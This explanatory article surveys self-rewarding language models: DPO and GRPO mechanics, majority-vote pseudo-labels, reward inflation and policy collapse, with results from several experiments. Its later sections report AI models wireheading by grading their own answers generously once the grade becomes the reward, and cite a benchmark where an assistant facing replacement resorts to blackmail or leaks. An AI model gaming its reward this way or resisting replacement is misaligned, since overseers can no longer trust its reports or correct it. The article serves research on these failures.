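# Self-rewarding language models and collapse under self-generated reward

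## What it means for a language model to reward itself

A self-rewarding language model supplies the reward for its own training, using its own judgments, samples or probabilities. For example, it may grade its own essays on a five-point scale, or earn a point whenever one of its answers to a mathematics problem agrees with most of its other answers. Developers usually take the reward from outside the model instead, by having people compare pairs of answers or a program check each answer against a known solution. Self-rewarding training often improves a model at first, but in many runs the scores later keep rising while the answers get worse and more alike.

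Self-reward is attractive partly because human labeling is expensive. Somebody has to write the answer key, software test or preference label for every new training problem. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call the human cost of scaling this up prohibitive, and add that reliable labels become harder to obtain at any price once models match or pass the experts in a field. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, start from that second problem, on the premise that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback. Developers usually fit a scoring model to human preferences and then freeze it. Such a model may be unable to give superhuman feedback, because human performance may limit what it learns and it stops improving while the model it scores goes on learning.

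### Sampling, scoring, adjusting

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model produces that answer to a given prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the **policy** when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers, and they call a single answer sampled from it during training a **rollout**.

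In each step of training on rewards, the software samples several rollouts for a prompt, and a scoring rule gives each one a number, the **reward**. The optimiser then changes the model's weights so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The next step samples from the altered policy. Training never supplies a correct answer, so it can only strengthen or weaken what the policy already produces now and then.

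*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the general formula. For each rollout, the training code computes the weight update that would raise the rollout's log-probability, then multiplies it by the rollout's **advantage**, which measures how much better the rollout scored than some baseline. A negative advantage reverses the update. The formula does not depend on the source of the score, so a score from the policy itself changes the weights as much as the same score from a proof checker would.

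### DPO and GRPO

Two algorithms account for most of the experiments on self-reward. The older one, direct preference optimization (**DPO**), comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It learns from pairs: a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For each pair the method computes a margin,

margin = β × [log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

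where π is the probability under the policy, π_ref the probability under a fixed reference model (normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training), and β a constant. The loss is −log σ(margin), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reducing the loss widens the margin, so the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly get more weight. The loss contains no term for how much better the preferred answer was, so a pair with scores of 5 and 1 looks just like a pair with scores of 4.1 and 4.0.

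Group relative policy optimization (**GRPO**), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works with whole groups of rollouts. For each question the software samples a group (64 in that paper), scores every member, and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, and a clipping rule limits the gain from moving any one token's probability far from its old value. Since the baseline is the group's mean, a reward matters only relative to the others in the group. If all 64 rollouts earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

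When nearly all the rollouts for a question earn the same reward, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the differences that remain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias towards questions with little variation in correctness. It also describes a drawback of removing the bias, which is that questions the model nearly always fails and only rarely gets right then count for less.

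Both methods can keep the policy close to the reference model. GRPO does this with a separate **KL penalty**, a term proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. DPO builds the constraint into its loss through β. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the constraint. A learned scorer is accurate only on the kind of text it was fitted to, so the policy should stay close to such text. Without the constraint, the policy may also narrow to a few high-reward answers. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient at 0.04. Many later projects dropped the penalty, so whether a given run used it has to be checked individually. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), for example, omits it on the grounds that its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or harmful. RLVR is reinforcement learning with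 **verifiable rewards**, which come from a check such as a known answer, a unit test or a proof checker.

### Accuracy and spread

Researchers report accuracy as **pass@1**, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and **pass@k**, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Two policies can have the same pass@1 but different pass@k. If a policy has a 25% chance of answering each problem correctly, its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@8 is about 90%, because eight independent tries rarely all fail. A policy that always solves one problem in four and never solves the others also has a pass@1 of 25%, but its pass@8 is still 25% because extra samples don't solve any more problems.

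In an early measurement, *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the most common answer among k samples but did not raise pass@k. The paper interprets this to mean that training made correct answers more probable when they were already among the model's likely outputs. The reward was ultimately based on known answers, so training that mostly redistributes existing probability is not unique to self-reward. This redistribution matters more, though, when the model also decides which answers should become more probable.

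**Entropy** measures how spread out the probabilities are. At one token position, it is the sum of −p log p over the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Low entropy means few outputs are likely, but those outputs can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues warn against treating either entropy or a finished answer's probability as the probability that the answer is correct, unless something else calibrates it.

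### Two families of self-reward

Self-rewarding schemes fall into two groups, depending on whether the model writes a judgment. In **self-judging**, the model is prompted to score or compare its own answers. Yuan and colleagues sampled four candidate answers to each prompt, had the same model score each from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, and paired the highest scorer with the lowest for DPO, discarding pairs with equal scores. The improved model then produced and judged the next batch. People wrote the rubric and the seed examples from which the model first learned to follow instructions and to grade, but they did not judge the new answers.

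The training code computes an **intrinsic reward** directly from the samples or the model's probabilities, without a written judgment. He and colleagues divide these rewards into those for agreement across rollouts and those for confidence within one rollout. Self-certainty, for example, is a confidence reward that is higher when the model's next-token distributions are further from uniform. The best-known agreement reward is the **majority-vote reward** in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025). The code extracts the final answer from each rollout in a group, then gives a reward of 1 to every rollout with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. The most common answer is a **pseudo-label**, meaning that training treats it as correct because the model produced it most often. Voting requires answers that a program can extract and match, so it suits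 mathematics but not most open-ended writing, where self-judging can still be used.

Published papers don't follow this division consistently. He et al. use "self-rewarding" only for the judging methods, which they exclude from their study. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses it for a reward equal to the answer's log-probability under the current policy, with no written verdict. Under the definitions here, that is an intrinsic reward.

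Methods in the same family can use different training algorithms. Zuo and colleagues used GRPO for their main results, then tried two other reinforcement-learning algorithms on a set of competition problems and got closely matching curves. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on majority votes with an online form of DPO.

### One group by hand

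Suppose the prompt asks how many positive divisors 36 has. The correct answer is 9. An easy mistake is to list the factor pairs and count two numbers for each, which counts 6 twice and gives 10. In this example, five of eight rollouts answer 10, two answer 9 and one answers 8. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to each rollout that answered 10 and 0 to the other three, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The table compares the resulting advantages with those that an answer key would have given.

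| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Advantage from the vote | Answer-key reward | Advantage from the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 9 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 8 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update raises the probability of the five rollouts that made the slip and lowers that of the two that did not. Each correct rollout is pushed down harder than each of the five is pushed up, because the advantages in a group must sum to zero and fewer rollouts went unrewarded than rewarded. (These figures divide by the group size of eight when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by seven, which is also common, gives slightly smaller values of +0.72 and −1.21.) The rule doesn't use the correct answer, so the same calculation would have pushed the model in the right direction if the five had been right.

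If, after some further updates, seven of the eight rollouts answer 10 and one answers 9, the advantages become +0.38 for each of the seven and −2.65 for the one correct rollout. Once all eight answer 10, every rollout earns full reward and every advantage is zero, so this group's rewards no longer change the policy. The average reward has risen from 0.625 to 1, while accuracy on the problem has fallen from two in eight to zero. This is **reward inflation**, a rise in self-reward without a matching rise in measured quality. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the characteristic failure of majority-vote training, in which a popular wrong answer takes a larger share of the vote each round. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens in real runs, because a real policy learns from thousands of prompts at once and changes made for one prompt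 affect its answers to the others.

### An older description of the problem

The general worry predates these methods. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of how machine-learning systems could cause accidents, lists feedback loops among the sources of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designer did not intend. In these loops, part of an objective can sometimes reinforce itself until it outweighs what the objective was supposed to represent. The paper gives the example of an advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger type. Larger type draws more clicks, which count as popularity, so a brief burst of interest can turn into permanent dominance. The paper treats this as a special case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

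In the divisor example, the early five-to-three lead corresponds to the burst, and the update corresponds to the larger type. One defence the 2016 paper suggests is to train the reward function beforehand and then hold it fixed, so that the system it scores cannot change it. The paper acknowledges that the reward function then stops learning. Yuan and colleagues set out to remove that limitation eight years later. The two works disagree about a trade-off, since a judge that changes with the policy can improve but can also get worse.

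### Three meanings of "collapse"

**Policy collapse**, the main concern with self-reward, is an end state in which the policy gives nearly the same output every time it is sampled, sometimes regardless of the prompt. He et al. call it "model collapse", which can be confused with a different phenomenon described below.

**Entropy collapse** is a measured fall in the policy's entropy to a very low level. It also happens under verifiable rewards. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes entropy that drops early in such training and keeps declining almost to zero. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on verifiable rewards with one or a few processors, Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025)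 traces the fall mainly to tokens with positive advantages, as one would expect when training keeps raising the probability of outputs that scored well. It also finds that calibration, the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy, is worse when the fall is more severe. Low entropy alone is weak evidence of policy collapse, because a policy that confidently gives a different, correct answer to each of a thousand questions also has low entropy.

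The third meaning comes from research on a different subject. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use "model collapse" for the degradation of successive generations of models, each trained on text that its predecessors wrote. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and later generations drift away from the original data altogether. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports at least eight definitions of the term in use. The effect appears in capable models. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model for three further rounds on its own unprompted text, and its average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6. Each round imitates the previous round's text without scoring or rewarding it, so findings about this process do not transfer directly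 to a policy that learns from its own grades.

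## Experiments in which the model judges its own answers

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University reported the experiment that gave self-rewarding language models their name. They used Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Later groups have repeated the design on smaller models, run it for more rounds and changed how the model judges its answers. Their results are more mixed, especially on benchmarks with known answers.

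### The original experiment

The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. For instruction following, Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 opening prompts with their top-ranked answers. They also needed examples of grading, but Open Assistant only ranks the several answers to each prompt and has no written grades. So they had an early version of the model write a short justification and a score out of 5 for each answer, and kept the outputs whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. Many of the scores were 4, so they removed some of those to stop the model from learning to give 4 to everything. That left 1,630 grading examples. Supervised training on both sets produced the first model, M1.

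The judging prompt tells the model to award up to five points, one at a time. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth requires a comprehensive, well-organised reply in the manner of an AI assistant, and the fifth requires expert quality with no extraneous content. The format made a large difference. Before any training on grading examples, the model's scores under this prompt ranked 65.1% of answer pairs the same way people had, compared with 26.6% under an existing prompt that described the five grades as a multiple-choice question.

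For the first round of self-reward, a separate model supplied new prompts. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times, and the average grade became the answer's score. Training M1 with DPO on 3,964 pairs of highest- and lowest-scoring answers produced M2. M2 repeated the process to produce 6,942 pairs for training M3. The paper counts M1 as the first of its three iterations, so the model learned from its own grades only twice.

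The rejected answers mattered. When the researchers left them out and added 11,254 answers with perfect scores to the supervised training data, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. SPIN, a method from the same period, needs no judge. It trains the model to prefer a human-written answer over one from the model's previous version. This requires a human answer for every prompt, and the difference between the two answers disappears once the model writes as well as the people did.

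### What improved and what did not

GPT-4 compared answers from successive versions of the model on 256 test prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, while M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate there rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. The researchers also judged 50 prompts themselves without knowing which model wrote each answer, and later versions again did better against the baseline.

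The AlpacaEval win rate did not improve on mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. On tests with answer keys, scores fell between M1 and M3 from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and from 57.5% to 53.1% on the harder ARC science questions, and stayed at 69.3–69.4% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Their explanation, that the training prompts had little to do with these skills, is plausible. Still, the evidence that the model improved is limited to GPT-4's preferences and the researchers' own judgments on 50 prompts.

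Yuan and colleagues also hoped that the judge would improve along with the answers, and it did improve slightly over two rounds of self-reward. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% before training on the grading examples to 78.7% for M1, 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3. Of the total rise of 16.6 points, 13.6 came from the grading examples, which had been filtered using human rankings, and 3.0 came from self-reward.

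### Help from outside

The model wrote the answers and graded them, but other parts of the experiment depended on people or on other models:

- Human rankings decided which grading examples the model learned from. When the researchers left these examples out, most scores came out as 4, the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs, and the resulting models lagged far behind.
- Llama 2-Chat 70B, a fixed model that Meta had aligned with more than a million human annotations, wrote the new training prompts.
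- Claude 2 chose the checkpoints. Every 200 training steps it compared the current answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint, and the researchers used its verdicts to decide when to stop.
- GPT-4 did most of the final evaluation.

Claude 2 acted as an outside judge that could end a round early if self-reward began to make the answers worse. The published curve therefore shows self-rewarding with an external check, and provides little evidence of how training would have gone without one.

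### Longer answers

Answers on AlpacaEval also got longer, from an average length of 1,092 for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. Yuan and colleagues pointed out that length correlates with estimated quality and might account for part of the gain. The training judge and the final judge are both language models. If both score longer answers higher, training that only lengthens the answers will look like progress on both measures.

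Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured how much of the gain remains after correcting for the evaluator's preference for longer answers. They ran three rounds of the original method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model a tenth the size, and reported both AlpacaEval's raw win rate and its length-controlled win rate, which applies this correction.

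| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-reward | 16.14% | 23.52% | 1,549 |
| After round 1 | 26.09% | 26.74% | 1,916 |
| After round 2 | 27.20% | 24.82% | 2,446 |
| After round 3 | 28.44% | 24.01% | 2,871 |

The first round brought a real but smaller improvement. In later rounds, the raw rate kept rising while the corrected rate lost most of its gain, so all three rounds look successful if one considers only the raw rate. On the weaker Mistral-7B, which the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, the corrected rate began at 10.65% and ended at 10.74%.

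This is a mild case of reward inflation. The correction removes one known bias, but GPT-4 still makes the underlying judgments, so any other bias that the training judge and the evaluator share would remain in the results.

### Two verdicts from one model

Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to the judge. One can use a model trained with DPO to compare two answers either by prompting it for a verdict or by computing each answer's implied reward. The implied reward is the answer's term in the DPO margin, β × log(π/π_ref).

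On Mistral-7B, the two methods disagreed on about half of all pairs, about as often as they would by chance. On newly generated pairs, the rate rose from 49.5% to 52.5% over three rounds. Results on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, suggest that the prompted judge caused most of the disagreement. It was right about 50% of the time on Mistral-7B and 60% on the Instruct version, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which it gave no preference. Labels from a judge that is right only half the time are effectively random, which would explain why training on them achieved little.

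The proposed remedy trains the two scorers to agree. At each step both estimate the probability that the first answer is better. When one of them is more than 70% confident, an extra loss pulls the other towards it, and a further term rewards confident predictions so that the scorers cannot agree by both settling at 50%. DPO then uses only the answer pairs on which both scorers prefer the same answer. The method also averages over four versions of the judging prompt, with the answers in both orders, and subtracts a penalty for length.

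With these changes, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92% on Mistral-7B and from 22.06% to 35.02% on the Instruct version. Training Mistral-7B with Skywork-Reward-8B, a separate reward model, gave a lower win rate of 15.91%. Mistral-7B's average response length still doubled, from 953 to 1,941, and GSM8K accuracy did not change.

On RewardBench, when two scorers inside the same network agreed on a pair, the labels were more accurate than those either scorer produced alone. Such agreement is still weak evidence of correctness, because both scorers depend on the same weights and can share a mistake. Under ordinary self-rewarding on the Instruct model, the accuracy of the labels they agreed on gradually fell from round to round.

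### Rounds four to six

Most of these experiments stop after two or three rounds, but *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) continued to a sixth model. It starts from a different weakness of the original design, which has to pick a winner even when two answers are about equally good. The label is then nearly arbitrary, but DPO treats it as certain, and whatever the model learns from it carries over to the next round's judge.

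Their models have around seven billion parameters. Prompted grading failed in the first round, when benchmark scores fell, so they ranked answers by the DPO-implied reward instead. The loop is otherwise the same, with five answers per prompt. Under this report's definitions, the DPO-implied reward is an intrinsic reward rather than self-judging, so the results bear on the original method only by analogy.

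CREAM has the current model and the previous round's model each rank the five answers. It measures how well the two orders match with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and converts the average over all prompts into a consistency rate C = (τ + 1)/2. The training loss mixes each pair with its own reversal:

loss = C × DPO(best over worst) + (1 − C) × DPO(worst over best)

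Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margin between the two answers, but the mixed loss is lowest at a finite margin, where σ(margin) = C. The optimal margin is about 2.4 when C is 0.92 and zero when C is 0.5, in which case the model should learn no preference.

The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks with known answers, for Llama 3. M1 is the model before any self-reward.

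| Method | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

The ordinary run would have counted as a small success if it had ended at M3, as the 2024 experiment did. Three rounds later it had lost twelve points, and GSM8K accuracy had dropped from 78.4% at M1 to 59.3%. No language model graded these tests, so a change in an evaluator's preferences cannot explain the fall. It is unknown whether a 70-billion-parameter model with a prompted judge would decline on the same schedule, because nobody in this line of work has published such a run. But the result means that good scores in a short run give no assurance about a longer one.

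Llama 2 was weaker to begin with and declined sooner, falling from 49.35% at M1 to 40.08% at M3. CREAM, which checks the model against its earlier self, kept the score at 50.51%. An outside reward model with access to the benchmarks' labels raised it to 59.35%, so CREAM's check prevented most of the harm but added little of the knowledge the model lacked. On Llama 3, the same outside reward model reached only 82.12%, slightly below CREAM.

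The average C in the first round does not fit this explanation well. It was 0.39, which by the formula gives the reversed pairs more weight than the chosen ones. Wang and colleagues consider this value acceptable, and C stayed between 0.81 and 0.92 in later rounds. Still, the low first-round value suggests that some of the early benefit came from damping the updates generally, rather than from distinguishing reliable preferences from unreliable ones.

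### Judging one step at a time

None of this helps much with mathematics, where the original method had shown no gain. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a single score is too coarse for a long solution. When they tested this with GPT-4o as the judge, its scores for whole solutions agreed with human evaluation at a rate of 0.32, while its comparisons of two candidate next steps agreed at 0.88.

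Their method therefore builds a solution step by step. The model proposes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs, and each candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The method uses the highest and lowest scorers as a DPO preference pair and adds the highest scorer to the solution. If all six tie, the search goes back one step.

Three rounds of a modified self-rewarding method, run after the initial supervised stage, raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 51.3% to 55.7% for the 7B Qwen2.5-Math model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the 72B model. Ordinary self-rewarding, which scores whole solutions, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 51.9% to 53.1%. The 72B model's accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.7% with the ordinary method, then fell to 55.8%.

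These averages somewhat overstate the method's gains, because two of the six benchmarks are competition exams with 30 and 40 problems, and they count as much as the large test sets. The 7B model gained ten points on the 40-problem exam by solving four more problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain is about 2.5 points for the 7B model and 1.3 for the larger one.

The models learned to judge almost entirely from outside data. The researchers trained a separate reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of labelled reasoning steps, used it to pick out good and bad steps, and had OpenAI's o1 write the judgments. Supervised training on about 4,200 of these examples raised the 7B model's judging accuracy from 57.2% to 92.8%. After three rounds of self-reward, it was 92.2%. The 72B model's accuracy was 95.6% before and after self-reward. The answers improved while judging accuracy barely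 changed, a clearer case of the 2024 pattern.

Neither design trains the judge directly after the first stage. A 2024 method called Meta-Rewarding tries to do this by having the model also evaluate its own judgments. Zhang and colleagues say it improved agreement in judging, but that self-rewarding methods of this kind had focused on instruction following and did poorly on mathematics. The same model also produces the meta-judgments, so the difficulty of relying on a model to judge its own output applies to them too.

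### Against a random score

A self-judge can appear to help when almost any training on the same answers would have helped. Replacing its scores with random ones tests for this, and *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) includes that control. The experiments use Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, and questions it already answers correctly in eight out of eight tries. Since every answer is correct, an answer key cannot be used to rank them, and any benefit has to come from differences in the quality of the reasoning.

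They ranked the answers in four ways: by the model's own pairwise judgments, by those of the much larger Qwen3-30B, by low average entropy, and at random. They then trained the model on each ranking with two methods. DPO uses only the top and bottom answers, while a variant of an older method called RRHF fits the model's probabilities to the entire ranking. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test set, where the model scores 67.83% before this training.

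| Source of the ranking | Trained with DPO | Trained on the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.74% | 64.57% |
| Model's own judgments | 69.34% | 55.43% |
| Low entropy | 71.17% | 70.50% |
| Qwen3-30B's judgments | 75.52% | 70.29% |

With DPO, the model gained 1.5 points from its own judgments and 7.7 from the stronger judge's, on identical questions. When the model had to fit the full ranking, its own judgments did far more damage than random ones, leaving it twelve points below the starting model. Merely noisy judgments would have produced a score close to that of random ones, so the model's judgments must have been systematically wrong. Hiss and colleagues found that they were, with the self-judge's rankings correlating at −0.2 with those of Qwen3-30B. Low entropy, which involves no judging, correlated at 0.56.

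On a simpler task, adding and subtracting strings of large numbers, the correlation was weakly positive (0.19) and self-judging helped. Training on the full ranking raised accuracy from 10.6% to 21.2%, compared with 19.4% for imitating the same correct answers. The same model can therefore be a usable judge of one kind of problem and a harmful judge of another, and its own scores don't show which. The study covers one small base model and a single round. The judge also saw each pair only once, so it is unclear how much of its error came from preferring whichever answer came first. Training an instruction-tuned version of the model on its own judgments barely changed its accuracy, which went from 84.32% to 84.14%.

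### Grading against a written specification

In the most recent design, the judge answers narrower questions. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, tries to improve a model's safety using only the model's own judgments and a document that describes how it should behave. Such documents, often called model specs or constitutions, are now common at AI companies. The one in *SIGMA* is adapted from the one Anthropic publishes for Claude, and its eight sections cover safety, ethics and helpfulness.

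The model, Qwen 3.6-27B, first writes its own exercises. Each contains a pair of dilemmas that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether somebody has authorised the action, and a checklist of yes-or-no questions for grading the reply. The model then checks the exercises and revises any that are trivially easy or whose checklist doesn't fit the specification. This yielded 14,274 prompts. An answer's grade is the share of checklist items it passes multiplied by the share of the specification's sections it complies with.

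In one version of the training, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt with the specification in view. The software discards those that violate any section, keeps the one with the best checklist score, and trains the model to imitate it. (A second version uses the grade directly as the reward in GRPO.) The imitation version gave these results:

- On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests that involve tools, the harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while performance on matched harmless tasks stayed the same.
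- On Agentic Misalignment, where an email assistant facing replacement can resort to blackmail, leaks or letting someone die, the rate of such actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.
- Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, slipped from 85.2% to 82.0%.

These effects are much larger than any in the earlier experiments, and they appear in multi-step tool-use settings although training used only single-turn conversations. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from self-grading. One baseline trained the model on a single ungraded answer per prompt, sampled with the specification in view, and this alone lowered the Agentic Misalignment rate to 11.6%. The researchers left out the usual filtering step because the specification judge had passed every sampled answer in a pilot and so provided no information for filtering. Most of the improvement on that test can therefore be achieved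 by training the model to imitate the answers it writes with the specification in view. The remaining eight points reflect the combined effect of SIGMA's harder prompts and its grading.

Where the grade was used as the training reward, the results depended on how it was defined. With GRPO, rewarding only compliance with the specification raised the AgentHarm score to 26.7, which was worse than before training. Rewarding only the checklist lowered it to 16.1 but did little for Agentic Misalignment. Only the product of the two rewards improved results on both benchmarks.

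The specification is a fixed text that people wrote, so it cannot drift with the policy as a learned sense of quality can. But the model still interprets it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training amplifies that interpretation, along with any flaws in the document. They also say that models may recognise safety tests as tests, in which case scores like these would overstate how safely they behave in use. They ran only one round, which cannot show whether a written standard prevents the decline that Wang and colleagues observed, because that decline set in gradually and became steep only at the fifth model.

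## Experiments in which the model's own grade is the reward

In the experiments above, the model's grades determined which answers training would favour, but the model was not rewarded for giving high grades. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had models write an answer and then grade it, and in one condition that grade is the reward. Training then changes how the model grades as well as how it answers, so it can raise its reward by answering better or by grading more generously.

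The second route is a form of **wireheading**, which means manipulating the process that measures reward instead of doing the task. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and ignored natural rewards such as food. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. In the usual case, the measurement works as designed but captures the goal poorly. A better measure would help then, but not when the agent controls the reading.

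### The dominance lemma

The theoretical part of the paper gives conditions under which wireheading beats honest work. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action, a_w, always yields an expected reward of 1 and is available in every state. Every task-focused action yields at most r_task, which is less than 1. The lemma states that a_w is then strictly better than any task-focused action in every state, for any discount factor γ from 0 up to but not including 1. (The discount factor sets how much later rewards count.)

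The proof is short. Choosing a_w forever earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can earn more, because 1 is the maximum at each step. A task-focused action earns at most r_task now and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, even if the agent behaves optimally from then on. The lead of a_w is therefore at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r_task + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r_task > 0

For a self-grading model, a_w means writing any answer and giving it full marks. A model that grades its answers accurately but sometimes answers wrongly averages less than 1, so it receives less reward than a model that always gives itself the top grade.

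The lemma's result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. It describes the best policy but does not show that training will find it. It also does not predict bad answers, since correct and nonsensical answers earn the same reward if both get full marks. Once every grade is perfect, the reward carries no information about the answer, and experiments are needed to find out what happens to accuracy.

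### Five hundred rounds

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An exact match decided whether arithmetic was correct. For summaries, "accuracy" was the ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. They compared three conditions:

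- In Control, the reward is the outside measure of accuracy.
- In Honest, the model also grades its own answer, but the reward ignores the grade.
- In Selfgrade, the grade is the reward.

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from using the model's own grade as the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In each round the model wrote one response and was then updated with REINFORCE, using a running average of earlier rewards as the baseline.

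On summarisation, Llama's reward under Selfgrade climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summarisation when the grade determined the reward and about 0.55 when it did not. On sentiment, grade inflation was about 0.20 under Selfgrade. Under Honest, it was near zero or negative on both sentiment and arithmetic.

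More than half of the summarisation gap therefore appeared without any incentive. Africa and Ting attribute that part to overconfidence, but the scale probably contributes too. Even the model trained directly on ROUGE scored only 0.20, so a model that fairly judged its summary decent and graded it 0.75 would count as inflating its grade by 0.55. The difference of 0.37 between the conditions is better evidence of wireheading than the headline figure of 0.92.

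Llama mostly abandoned the task under Selfgrade, but Mistral still answered 75% of arithmetic problems correctly while inflating its grades, as the lemma allows. The experiment used only two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one very simple way to cheat. It shows that models can learn to wirehead quickly, but gives little indication of what a much larger model would do.

### Adding a point to every grade

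A grader that becomes more generous towards every answer affects most self-reward schemes less than one might expect from these numbers. Suppose a model samples four answers, A to D, which a fair judge would grade 4, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares that judge with one that adds a point to every grade and one that adds three points to C alone, perhaps because C sounds confident.

| Judge | A | B | C | D | Grade minus group mean | DPO pair |
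|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | A over D |
| One point more for every answer | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | A over D |
| Three points more for C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | +0.75, −0.25, +1.75, −2.25 | C over D |

Giving every answer an extra point does not affect training. DPO still trains on the same pair, and GRPO subtracts a mean that has risen by the same point and divides by an unchanged standard deviation. The bias towards C changes both the DPO pair and the GRPO advantages, so training would teach the model to write more answers like C. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses similar reasoning to detect reward hacking. It plots the training judge's scores alongside those of a stronger judge from another model family and checks whether the two curves diverge, because a fixed bias in either judge only shifts its curve by a constant.

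Uniform inflation is harmless only while there is room on the scale. If grades stop at 5, a second extra point ties A and B, and enough inflation ties all four, leaving nothing to learn from. Rules with a fixed cut-off, such as keeping every answer with a perfect score, also admit worse answers as grades rise.

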